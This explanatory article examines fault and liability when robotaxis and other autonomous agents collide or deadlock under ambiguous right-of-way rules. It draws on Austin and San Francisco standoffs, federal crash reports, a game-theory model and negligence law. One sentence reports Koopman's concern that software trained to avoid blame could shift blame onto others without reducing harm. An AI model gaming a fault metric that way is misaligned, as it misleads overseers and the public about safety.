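# Assigning fault when autonomous agents collide under unclear right-of-way rules

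## What makes a collision between autonomous agents hard to blame on anyone?

Assigning fault among autonomous agents means deciding who did wrong, and how badly, when two or more systems that choose their own actions claim the same resource at once and harm or blockage results. The resource may be a stretch of road, a warehouse aisle, an orbit, a place in a stock exchange's order book or a file that several programs are editing. When a clear rule settles who goes first, fault is usually quick to determine because someone broke the rule. It is harder to determine when the rule is vague, disputed or doesn't cover the situation, because each agent may have followed the rule as its software interpreted it. Work on the problem draws on tort law (the law of private wrongs and compensation), economics and the formal models engineers use to specify safe behavior.

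A recent case from Austin, Texas, shows the difficulty at low stakes. In late October 2026 a video circulated of three driverless taxis stuck on a narrow street with parked cars along both sides. The fullest written account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (快科技, 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji. A white Jaguar run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, met a box-shaped vehicle from Amazon's Zoox head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab was caught up with them. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward and did not give way, while the Cybercab tried reversing to make room. All three were still stuck after several moves back and forth. The account omits what the Zoox did and how the jam ended, and it includes no comment from the companies. A day earlier, Herger had posted video of a face-off among the same three makes in *First Robotaxi Triell*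 (2026), without naming the city or describing who did what. The evidence is a bystander's description at second hand, and it would not support a finding against any of the three firms.

快科技 attributes the deadlock to cars from different companies running separate software that cannot negotiate, and to the lack of the eye contact and hand gestures that human drivers use. That can only be part of the explanation, because cars from the same company evidently can also fail to settle who backs up. In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco, and two of them had apparently touched, according to KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). InsideEVs reported that what appeared to be a Waymo technician got into one and moved it.

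On November 4, Alvarez (2026) reported a second Austin standoff in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*. A Cybercab passenger photographed a Waymo stopped nose to nose with the car and wrote that the Waymo had turned right at a light into the wrong lane. If the passenger is right, there is little to argue about because the Waymo broke the rule about which side of the road to drive on, whereas nobody can point to a rule like that in the standoff on the narrow street.

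### Cause, fault and liability

An *agent* here is a system that chooses its own actions, such as a robotaxi, a warehouse robot, a trading program or a program built on a language model. A *collision* is harm or blockage caused by two or more agents claiming the same resource at once. Collisions include physical contact and jams like the one in Austin.

A *right-of-way norm* is a written or customary rule about which agent may use a contested resource first. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines right-of-way as a preferential right to occupy a certain space for a certain time, which exists only where two road users might conflict. Each contested area has one owner at any moment. Everyone else must keep out unless the owner gives permission, and a non-owner who intrudes is responsible for the accident.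 Blame is then easy to assign, provided that both vehicles agree on who the owner is. The paper's main model secures this agreement by assuming that all vehicles know the same principles and will cooperate. That assumption fails under an *ambiguous norm*, one that competent agents can reasonably read in different ways in the case at hand, because two vehicles can each conclude that they are the owner.

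When people talk about who "caused" a crash, they mix three further ideas. Suppose vehicle A drives slowly into a one-lane gap between parked cars while the far end is empty. Vehicle B then turns into the street at twice the speed limit and cannot stop in time.

- A's *causal contribution* is how far its conduct changed the chance of the collision, whether or not the conduct was wrong. It was large here, because with A still at the curb there would have been nothing to hit.
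- *Fault* means falling short of the conduct that a norm or standard of care required. A has none. B was speeding and has plenty.
- *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for the harm. If the law makes owners answer for their vehicles, it falls on the company that owns B, even if that company maintained and supervised the car impeccably.

An agent can also be at fault without having helped cause the collision. If A had been driving with a dead tail lamp, it would have broken an equipment rule, but the lamp would have made no difference to a head-on crash at noon.

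### Four ways for a norm to be ambiguous

**No rule covers the case.** The Austin street is an example. Under the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, drivers who meet from opposite directions must keep right. On a road with room for only one line of traffic each way, each must give the other at least half of the main traveled portion or, if that is impossible, as much of the road as possible. This rule seems to have been written for two vehicles squeezing past each other. Where only one fits, both can give up all the room they have and still be blocked, and the rule does not specify which should wait or reverse. A neighboring section requires a driver who has to cross the center line to get around an obstruction to yield to oncoming traffic on the unobstructed side, but with cars parked along both curbs, neither side is unobstructed. The city cannot add a special rule for robotaxis,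 because the code bars local governments from regulating the operation of automated vehicles.

**The rule is vague.** At an ordinary Texas crossing without signs or signals, a driver must yield to a vehicle approaching from the right "in a proximity that is a hazard." The code doesn't define that proximity as a distance or time. Suppose the vehicle on the left runs one company's software, which counts another vehicle as a hazard when it is less than two seconds away. The vehicle on the right runs another company's software, which uses four seconds, and the actual gap is three. The left vehicle enters the crossing, and the right one continues because its software predicts that the other will wait. Both programs have applied the statute. After a crash, the code provides a presumption that a driver who had to yield and then collided did not yield. But this helps an investigator more than it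 helps a programmer, who needed the threshold beforehand. Zhao and colleagues observe that most traffic rules are mainly meant to assign responsibility after a violation and give limited guidance to a machine that has to compute its next move.

**Two rules conflict.** Each may be clear when read alone. Take the same kind of crossing, with three vehicles arriving together. A comes from the south and wants to turn left, B comes from the north going straight, and C comes from the west going straight. Texas requires a left-turning driver to yield to oncoming traffic, so A must yield to B. C is on B's right, so B must yield to C. A is on C's right, so C must yield to A. Every vehicle owes priority to another and the duties run in a circle. All three stop, after which each may proceed when it can do so safely, in no particular order. (The example is an illustration; the rules are the real ones.)

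**Written rule and local custom differ.** When nothing more specific applies, most human drivers give a contested spot to whoever can occupy it faster and more easily, a habit that Zhao and colleagues call first come, first served. If a vehicle reaches an unmarked crossing from the left slightly ahead of one from the right, custom lets it go first, but the statute requires it to wait if the other is close enough. An agent on the left that learned from recordings of local traffic will go, and an agent on the right that follows the statute will go too. If the two programs are swapped, both vehicles wait. The same disagreement therefore causes a crash or a standoff depending only on which software is on which side. Moving a fleet abroad can produce a similar mismatch, since right-of-way means different things in different countries.

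Blame is easier to assign when the written rule and custom diverge, because an accuser can cite the rule against the party that followed custom. On the Austin street, an accuser would have to build the standard of care from scratch. Vague rules fall somewhere between, because a rule exists but nobody can say precisely when it was broken.

### A norm that selects one of two outcomes

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates what a right-of-way norm does. Two identical vehicles meet at a gap with room for one, and each chooses, simultaneously and without signaling, to go or to yield. If both go, they crash and each loses 10. If only one goes, it gains 1 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each loses 1 to the standoff.

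| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | A −10, B −10 | A 1, B 0 |
| **A yields** | A 0, B 1 | A −1, B −1 |

When one vehicle goes and the other yields, neither could do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. There are two here, one where A goes and one where B goes, and the payoffs don't favor either.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without conferring. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places and times would have worked as well, but these stood out. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. The philosopher David Lewis developed the idea further in *Convention* (1969). He defined a convention as a regularity in behavior that people follow in a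 recurring situation because each expects the others to follow it and prefers to follow it if they do, even though another regularity would have worked as well. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Priority to the right fits that description closely. Priority to the left would work equally well if everyone used it. A norm of this kind needs some difference between the vehicles that both can detect, such as position or time of arrival, because an instruction that applies identically to both gives no reason for one to go and the other to wait. The Texas provision on oncoming vehicles lacks such a difference. It requires each driver to give the other as much room as possible, so both have the same duty and the provision doesn't determine which one should go and which should wait.

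Without a shared norm, identical agents have to fall back on chance. Let *p* be the probability that the other vehicle goes. Going then has an expected payoff of 1 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p*, or 1 − 11*p*. Yielding has an expected payoff of 0 × *p* − 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* − 1. If one option were better, both vehicles would take it, and each would then have done better by switching. Symmetrical behavior is therefore stable only where the two options are equally good:

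1 − 11*p* = *p* − 1, so *p* = 1/6.

Each vehicle goes one time in six. In 1 encounter out of 36, both go and crash. In 25, both yield and neither gets through. In the remaining 10, one vehicle goes while the other waits. The average payoff is −5/6 for each vehicle. Under a norm, the favored vehicle gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 0, so even an agent that the norm always placed last would do better than with no norm.

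Standoffs outnumber crashes 25 to 1 in this game, and extra caution widens the gap. If the loss from a crash is 100 instead of 10, *p* becomes 1/51, crashes fall to about 1 encounter in 2,600, and standoffs rise to 96 percent. An expert quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* described the same effect on real streets, saying that each vehicle acts independently to stay safe, which can produce confusion in close quarters. A developer can reduce crashes by making the software weigh them more heavily, but this causes more standoffs, and no choice of weight determines which of two identical cars should go first.

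Real vehicles creep, brake, reverse and watch each other, rather than making a single choice without seeing what the other does. Zhao and colleagues count changes of speed, along with horns, lights and gestures, as a kind of implicit communication. The Waymo's edging forward could have signaled a claim to the gap, and the Cybercab's reversing could have signaled an offer to yield it. But such signals need their own convention, because they only help if both programs interpret them the same way. A car that backs up may be giving way or may only be lining itself up for another attempt.

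### Reasonable conduct on both sides

In the game, going is roughly reasonable when the probability that the other vehicle will go is below 1/6, because going then has a higher expected payoff than yielding. An agent therefore needs to be a little over 83 percent sure that the other will yield. At the unmarked crossing, A is on the left and has arrived first. Its software follows first come, first served, an order that other vehicles respected nine times in ten in its training data. B is on the right, and its software follows the statute, which other vehicles also respected nine times in ten. For each of them, going has an expected payoff of −0.1 and yielding has one of −0.9. Both go, and both lose 10. An investigator who examined either decision alone would find it defensible. The collision resulted from the mismatch between the two readings of right of way, which is not something either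 vehicle did.

A good reply to this is that a competent agent should know which norms people dispute, and should not treat a general record of nine in ten as the odds at a crossing where custom and statute conflict. If A had put the chance of B's going at even one in four, yielding would have been the better choice. This reply shifts the question of fault from how an agent read the norm to whether it should have foreseen another reading. But if B reasons the same way, both yield, and the result is a standoff instead of a crash. An investigator might also examine the seconds after the first decision, when each vehicle could see that the other had not yielded and may still have had room to brake. Which of these failings counts as fault in law depends on which legal test applies.

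### From the software to someone who can pay

Even a clear finding against one agent doesn't settle who is liable, because software has no money to pay damages. Texas law settles part of this question. While an automated driving system is engaged, the law treats the system as the vehicle's operator, including when judging whether the vehicle obeyed traffic law. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* raises the question of who gets the ticket when a driverless car breaks the rules. In Texas, the citation goes to the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle runs under a state authorization, to the holder of that authorization. Commercial driverless services need one.

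Compensation for a damaged car or an injured passenger is separate from a ticket, which penalizes a traffic violation. Texas law requires automated vehicles to have a recording device and either liability coverage or self-insurance, but its provisions on these vehicles contain no formula for dividing a loss between two companies whose cars collide.

Fault for an autonomous agent's actions may lie with its developer, its operator or its owner. A single company may fill all three roles, or they may be split among firms that know little about each other's work. The developer decided how the software interprets an unclear norm. The operator decided to send the vehicle down streets with room for one car, and chose how soon a human steps in when it gets stuck. The owner may have done no more than buy it. How well the vehicle drove does not always show whether any of them was at fault. The program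 can make a poor choice at the gap even though its developer took every precaution that anyone could have expected. The developer can also be at fault when the program makes the best choice available, for releasing a car that had no procedure for backing out of a one-lane street.

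## What happened when automated vehicles met others under unclear rules, and who was blamed?

In the United States, the companies that run driverless vehicles write most of the public record of their crashes. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required them under its Standing General Order to report crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Each report combines coded fields, such as speed, weather, injuries and towing, with a narrative in the company's own words. The report does not determine who was at fault. NHTSA also warns that early reports can be incomplete because a company must file on time even if it has not verified the information or does not agree with it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read several years of reports for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research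 group funded by insurers. They found in *Rise of the machines* that companies redact parts of nearly every narrative and sometimes all of it.

Who writes a crash narrative seems to affect how readers interpret the crash. For *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read about 2,650 of these narratives and determine, from the geometry of the contact alone, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the reports' coded fields for damaged areas indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model agreed on only 7. Jang concludes that the model drifted toward the companies' framing. That sample is small, but the narratives also omit basic facts. Of 112 reports whose fields record an airbag deployment, at least 20 have a narrative that doesn't mention it. A crash filing is best read as one party's account, though it is usually the most detailed one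 available.

### Wrong guesses about human drivers

On February 14, 2016, a self-driving Lexus that Google was testing hit a city bus in Mountain View, California. Google told the state that the car and its test driver had both "believed the bus would slow or allow" the car to continue, according to METRO Magazine's *Google autonomous car strikes Calif. city bus* (2016). The bus driver kept going. According to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*, the Lexus pulled out at 2 mph and its left front fender struck the right side of the bus, which was traveling straight at 15 mph.

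Nobody with authority to assign fault did so at the time. The police did not come to the scene, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Self-Driving Car In Fender-Bender With VTA Bus*. The transit agency said its driver was not to blame, according to Vision Systems Design's *Google self-driving car collides with bus in minor accident*, although a spokeswoman told DW that the agency was still reviewing the incident. An independent claims adjuster had not yet decided on liability. In a statement printed by Press Herald, Google accepted "some responsibility," saying there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. It also called the crash an example of the negotiation that is a normal part of driving.

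Google's reason is about having contributed to the collision, and it applies equally to the bus, which would not have been hit if it had stayed still. To assign fault, someone would also have had to establish which vehicle was entitled to the space.

Six years later, another wrong prediction led to a recall. On June 3, 2022, a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, was making an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) that its software had predicted the oncoming car would turn right, directly into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard mid-turn to leave room. The other driver, who presumably expected the robotaxi to clear the intersection, left the turn lane, went straight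 on and hit its right rear side. Gizmodo reported two injuries.

In this case the police named the other driver as the "party at most fault," citing that driver's speed and lane. Cruise nevertheless stopped its whole fleet from making unprotected left turns and released new software on July 6. In late August it filed a recall of the old version, which had been running on 80 vehicles. Cruise said the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. It also stressed that the crash was rare, the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns.

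The police finding and the recall are compatible because a car can be less at fault than the driver who hit it and still have a defect. The police compared the conduct of two parties in one crash, while a recall concerns whether a product carries a risk its maker should remove. The wording "at most fault" also allows for Cruise having an unspecified share of the fault.

Nearly three years later, a Zoox robotaxi crashed in Las Vegas after a similar error, this time with no speeding driver to blame. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30610-10473* (2025), a third-party copy of the federal filing, contains Zoox's account. On April 8, 2025, the driver of a passenger car appeared to begin a left turn across the empty robotaxi's lanes. Zoox's software predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. But the driver had stopped abruptly to let the robotaxi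 pass. The robotaxi braked hard and hit the car's left front. Zoox notified the police, but they sent no one, so no officer assigned fault. The driver later claimed neck, back and wrist pain. Zoox added the claim to the narrative in June, but the copy's summary field still reads "No Injuries Reported."

Zoox's narrative describes the contact as "unavoidable," but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed on May 1, traces the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" by the robotaxi's software. The error arose at speeds above 40 mph, when a car crept out of a driveway toward the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. Zoox paused its driverless operations after the crash and replaced the software on all 270 affected vehicles by April 17. Both descriptions can be true, because contact became unavoidable once the robotaxi had committed to a path that was safe only if the other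 car kept moving. Whether Zoox was at fault depends on the seconds before that, when its software assigned too much certainty to one prediction of what the car would do.

The Las Vegas crash also shows that two vehicles can collide when both yield, whereas in the simple game they end up in a harmless standoff. The human driver stopped, and the robotaxi steered around the place where it predicted the car would be. Either maneuver would have worked if the other vehicle had not yielded. A moving vehicle often cannot yield without guessing what the other will do, and a wrong guess then does as much harm as wrongly claiming priority.

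### Machines that met other machines

The best-documented collision between machines from two companies took place in Los Angeles on December 27, 2024, when a Waymo turning right hit a sidewalk delivery robot run by Serve Robotics. Serve told TechCrunch that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, as was still the company's practice at intersections (*A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles*, 2024).

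According to Waymo's narrative in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-9560* (2025), the robotaxi had a green light, and the robot was in the crosswalk against a steady red hand, the "don't walk" signal. The robot stopped partway, and the robotaxi proceeded with its turn, presumably predicting that the robot would stay where it was. The robot then set off again, and the front of the Waymo hit it at 4 mph. In the video that TechCrunch described, the robot had reached the curb, backed up a little to correct its line and started toward the ramp. Whoever was guiding the robot probably saw the pause as just part of finishing the crossing, but there was no agreed signal to convey that to the Waymo's software.

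Neither account mentions a police officer, regulator or court. Waymo's mention of the red hand suggests that the robot was at fault, but TechCrunch could not tell from the video whether it had crossed against the light. Waymo reported damage to both machines, while TechCrunch wrote that neither was damaged. A Waymo spokesperson said that the software had correctly recognized the robot as an inanimate object, and that the company programs its cars to be more cautious around pedestrians. If a delivery robot in a crosswalk is entitled to the same treatment as a pedestrian, classifying it as an inanimate object is part of the problem. Neither company gave TechCrunch a concrete answer about who would be liable after a more damaging crash. Both said they had been in touch to avoid a repeat.

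When both vehicles belong to one company, outsiders have little reason to ask which was at fault. In July 2025, two Waymos collided while leaving adjacent stalls in a Phoenix parking lot, according to Waymo's narrative in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-11424* (2025). The first backed out and stopped, preparing to pull forward and to the left. The second, in the stall to its left, then began to back out. The first moved forward, and its front left corner hit the side of the second. Waymo did not report what either car's software predicted. Both cars were towed, and the filing lists no investigating agency. A bystander's video from Phoenix's airport on July 30 probably shows the same crash, although LatestLY (2025) placed the crash in the video between 3 and 4 p.m. and Waymo's filing gives 1:27 p.m.

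An investigator could fault the second car for backing out beside a vehicle that was already in the aisle and about to move, or the first for driving forward into a vehicle that was already moving. If the cars had belonged to different firms, their insurers would have had to decide which car was at fault or divide the loss. Waymo developed, operated and owned both, so it bore the damage to both cars regardless of which was at fault.

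Such crashes are hard to count. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise vehicles in April and May 2023, and Waymo (2025) lists another report involving two of its vehicles, one legally parked. Teoh and colleagues ask for an identifying number for each crash rather than each company, because one crash can involve several automated vehicles. Their study also leaves out 88 incidents off public roads, and Jang's leaves out 222 reports from parking lots. Those exclusions make sense for a comparison with human drivers, whose parking-lot crashes seldom enter police data, but they remove the places where vehicles from one fleet gather. A crash like the one in Phoenix would not appear in either study's results.

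### Dark signals in San Francisco

A power cut in San Francisco caused a much larger blockage than the three-car standoff in Austin. It knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks across a section of the city. Waymo had trained its cars to ask remote staff for guidance at a dead signal. So many cars asked at once that they overwhelmed the staff, and many of the robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic. Human drivers could reasonably have expected them to take turns, as at a four-way stop.

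Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* includes no judgment except Waymo's own. Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, told an NHTSA forum that the usual safeguard had been counterproductive. Waymo concluded that a car should be able to recognize when the extra caution is no longer appropriate, treat the intersection as a four-way stop and proceed even if nobody has answered.

It is hard to find a faulty decision by any one of these cars, since asking a person for help is prudent for a single car at a dead signal. The weakness was Waymo's choice to give the same instruction to a whole fleet that shared a limited pool of helpers. The rule about dark signals was not especially obscure, since Waymo could state afterward what its cars should have done, but the company had not permitted the cars to apply it on their own.

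### How often reviewers blame the automated vehicle

These cases were newsworthy or led to recalls, so they are weak evidence of how fault is usually assigned. Teoh and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They started with 1,692 federal reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024, merged duplicates into 977 incidents, and kept the 736 that were actual crashes on public roads with the automation driving. The three researchers then judged from each narrative whether the automated vehicle was the primary contributor to the crash, settling disagreements by majority or discussion.

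| Was the automated vehicle the primary contributor? | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 52 | 7.1% |
| Maybe | 25 | 3.4% |
| No | 657 | 89.3% |
| Unknown | 2 | 0.3% |

Most of these crashes were trivial. Of the 159 that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, the automated vehicle was or may have been the primary contributor in 23, or 14 percent, compared with about 10 percent of all the crashes. Its share of responsibility therefore looks somewhat larger in more serious crashes, though still small. All of these judgments rest on narratives that the companies wrote. The classification also allows only one primary contributor per crash, so the table has no natural place for a collision to which two vehicles contributed equally.

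Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a more recent review, covers only crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. A journalist read Waymo's reports on 78 such driverless crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo. In the remaining four, fault seemed mixed or unclear. In one of these, in Palo Alto, a Waymo stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist who was riding against a red light, and the cyclist hit its side. The crash might not have happened if the Waymo had kept moving.

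The count of four disputable cases is probably too low, because most of the categories describe who hit whom. One of the two no-contact crashes began when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not cleared to use. It stopped in the right lane about 30 meters past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it safely, but a fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck while steering around it, and the pickup went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Understanding AI treats this as one of Waymo's worst mistakes, yet it is not among the four. Another Waymo was hit while standing in a no-stopping zone in San Francisco. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask whether the stop was lawful, or whether a taxi would have stopped there. These tests, one based on the written rule and the other on custom, could give different answers.

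Crash rates do not show who caused the crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles were in 1.28 crashes of police-reportable severity per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. The gap was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rates were about equal. In its own analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or worse. Its competitors do not publish enough mileage data to calculate comparable rates.

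Injury figures make driverless cars look slightly safer than they are, because many are empty. About half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analyzed had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. They do not explain the gap in the number of crashes, which is large on its own.

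### Crashes that count against nobody

Waymo's headline figures count crashes regardless of fault, but some of the industry's supporters would rather count only those the robotaxi caused or was otherwise to blame for. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for almost 30 years, argues against this in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*. His central example is a robotaxi that brakes harder or less predictably than people do, so drivers used to human habits keep rear-ending it. The law may blame the following driver every time, which would leave these crashes out of an at-fault count. But if the robotaxi is in twice as many crashes as a human driver, its passengers are in twice as much danger, and Koopman asks whether the extra injuries are supposed not to count.

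Koopman adds that the companies hold the evidence and have a strong incentive to blame others. One company described a towed vehicle as "improperly" positioned after two of its robotaxis hit it during the same tow, and later issued a recall to fix the problem. Court findings would be more independent, but they can take years, and a company can settle without admitting anything. Koopman also describes a robotaxi that turned left in front of a speeding car. One person in each vehicle was injured. The company cited the other driver as "at most fault," but in Koopman's view that did not make the turn safe. He does not name the company, but the details match the Cruise crash of June 2022.

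Those who favor counting blame reasonably argue that a company cannot control other people's driving, and that it seems unfair to mark down a car because a drunk driver hit it at a red light. They also argue that if robotaxis are never at fault, crashes should become much rarer as robotaxis replace human drivers. This last argument is the weakest, because two cars that read an ambiguous norm differently can collide without either being clearly at fault. A tally of at-fault crashes would not count such a collision against either company, so both could keep perfect records while their cars went on hitting each other. Koopman also worries that software trained to avoid blame could get better at shifting it onto others without reducing harm.

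Teoh and colleagues estimate that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers. The uncertainty is wide, from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often, but a doubling like the one in Koopman's example is well outside that range. A count of at-fault crashes would not have shown this difference, because nearly all of these collisions would have been blamed on the driver behind. Still, Understanding AI found a couple of crashes that fit Koopman's concern, in which someone rear-ended a Waymo that may have braked for no reason. In one of them, the Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

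Koopman proposes tracking both harm per mile, regardless of blame, and the number of crashes caused by the robotaxi's own negligence. Comparing the two would show whether a fleet had made roads safer or had only shifted the blame. The negligence measure would need independent review, an agreed way to divide blame and a rule for cases still in court. None of these routinely exists.

Even the first measure needs a rule for dividing deaths among vehicles. Koopman splits each death equally among the vehicles in the crash, so that the totals for all fleets add up to the real number of deaths. When he wrote, this gave Waymo a third of a death from a three-vehicle crash and a seventh from a seven-vehicle crash, about 0.47 in all. He called this roughly comparable to human drivers, who he estimated had a 63 percent chance of a fatal crash over 100 million miles. But 63 percent is the probability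 of at least one fatal crash. The expected number is 1, on his assumption of one per 100 million miles, so Waymo's 0.47 looks better than he suggests. Two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo is comparable to human drivers or better.

Fault also depends on how much of the driving before a crash is judged. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB, the federal crash-investigation board, put the car's speed at 17 mph. The limit was 25 mph, although a 15 mph school zone began about 40 feet away. Waymo said that the car braked to 6 mph before contact and that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Koopman (2026) replies in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison begins only when the child comes into view, and that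 a careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars at drop-off time would already have been going more slowly.

Waymo and Koopman disagree here about the car's *baseline conduct*, not about how the car reacted. Baseline conduct is what the car should have been doing, which an assessor compares with what it did. NHTSA opened an investigation into the same point, asking whether the car had exercised appropriate caution given the school and the children nearby. The Zoox crash in Las Vegas raises the same question.

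### Whom people blame

Juries, customers and legislators also decide whom to hold responsible, so their judgments matter as well as those in police reports and recalls. Psychologists have mostly studied how people assign responsibility in cases with one automated vehicle and the people in or around it. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 members of a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine a crash involving a self-driving ambulance whose crew did not have to touch the wheel or pedals. Respondents chose the party most responsible and then estimated its share of the total responsibility.

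Most of the 34 respondents blamed the crew on board. For ordinary driving, 21 (62 percent) chose the crew, 8 chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and 5 chose the fire department. For emergency driving, the numbers were 19, 9 and 6. The 18 people who chose the crew both times assigned it about 85 percent of the responsibility on average. Respondents were about 0.63 standard deviations more anxious about emergency driving, but 30 of the 34 named the same party in both conditions.

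The sample is small and comes from one station, and the respondents were judging people who do the same job as they do and have a professional duty to look after the vehicle. Everyone also answered about ordinary driving first, which may have encouraged consistent answers. Still, the result agrees with part of the earlier research that Yamazoe and Yamaguchi review. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for how a human operator can take the blame for an automated system they barely control. Other studies found that observers blamed even the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm. But Zhai and colleagues found that people assigned less responsibility to humans as automation increased, and Li and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and government more responsible when an automated vehicle caused a crash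 than when a human driver did.

The Himeji survey did not cover a crash between two automated vehicles, so it cannot show how people would divide blame between two companies' software. Its respondents could also blame a crew, which an empty robotaxi does not have. The closest equivalent in the Los Angeles crash was the Serve employee who was supervising the delivery robot remotely when the Waymo hit it.

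## How does the law divide a loss when both sides misread the rule?

Courts deal with most road crashes through the law of negligence, under which people pay for the harm their carelessness causes. A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damages, according to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The unmarked crossing described earlier shows how each step works. A went first by local custom, while B, on A's right, relied on the statute. Suppose for now that people were driving, and that B's owner lost $100,000 in the crash.

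Drivers owe a duty of care to other road users. *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, 2019) describes this duty as rarely contentious in English courts. It is no more contentious in American courts.

Breach means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken, so an honest misreading of the rule is not enough of an excuse. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) for this principle. In that case, a man ignored repeated warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard. The English court compared him with a person of ordinary prudence and gave no weight to his own best judgment. A's driver may sincerely have believed that custom gave A priority, but that belief helps only if a reasonable driver could have held it.

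Custom is evidence of what is reasonable, though courts can find a whole trade careless. Judge Learned Hand did so in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A traffic statute usually carries more weight than custom. In many American states, breaking such a statute without an excuse is a breach of duty in itself. But a jury would first have to decide whether A broke the statute, which depends on whether B was close enough to be "a hazard" when A set off.

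The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the breach. This does little to distinguish the two drivers, because either could have prevented the crash by waiting. Negligence also requires harm, which rules out claims over many standoffs. The companies whose taxis got stuck in Austin lost time and perhaps fares, but courts seldom award negligence damages for lost money without an injury or property damage.

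If neither driver breached the duty of care, B's owner bears the whole $100,000, because negligence law leaves a loss with the person who suffered it unless someone else's fault caused it. If only A's driver breached the duty, A pays all of it. In the difficult case, both drivers did. A's driver should have foreseen that someone on the right might rely on the statute, and B's driver should have braked on seeing A enter. Suppose a jury puts 60 percent of the fault on A and 40 percent on B.

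### One crash under each rule

Under *contributory negligence*, a claimant whose own fault contributed to the harm recovers nothing. The rule goes back to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), in which a man rode too fast into a pole that a neighbor had left across the road. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still apply it. In those states, B's owner would recover nothing, even though A was more at fault.

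Under *pure comparative negligence*, which California adopted in 1975, the court reduces the claimant's damages by the claimant's share of the fault. If A is 60% at fault and B is 40% at fault, B's owner would recover $60,000 of a $100,000 loss. If A's owner had suffered that loss instead, A's owner would recover $40,000, even though A was mostly to blame.

*Modified comparative negligence* works the same way up to a threshold. Claimants recover nothing in Texas if their share of responsibility is greater than 50 percent, and in Georgia if it is 50 percent or more.

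| Rule | B (40% at fault) loses $100,000 and recovers | A (60% at fault) loses $100,000 and recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative negligence | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Modified comparative negligence | $60,000 | $0 |

The fault threshold for recovery matters a lot when a rule is ambiguous, because two defensible readings tend to push the split toward 50/50. At that split, a claimant with a $100,000 loss recovers $50,000 in Texas and nothing in Georgia. If a Texas jury assigns the claimant 51 percent of the fault instead of 50, the claimant recovers nothing there either. Nobody can measure fault that precisely, especially when the parties disagree about what the rule required.

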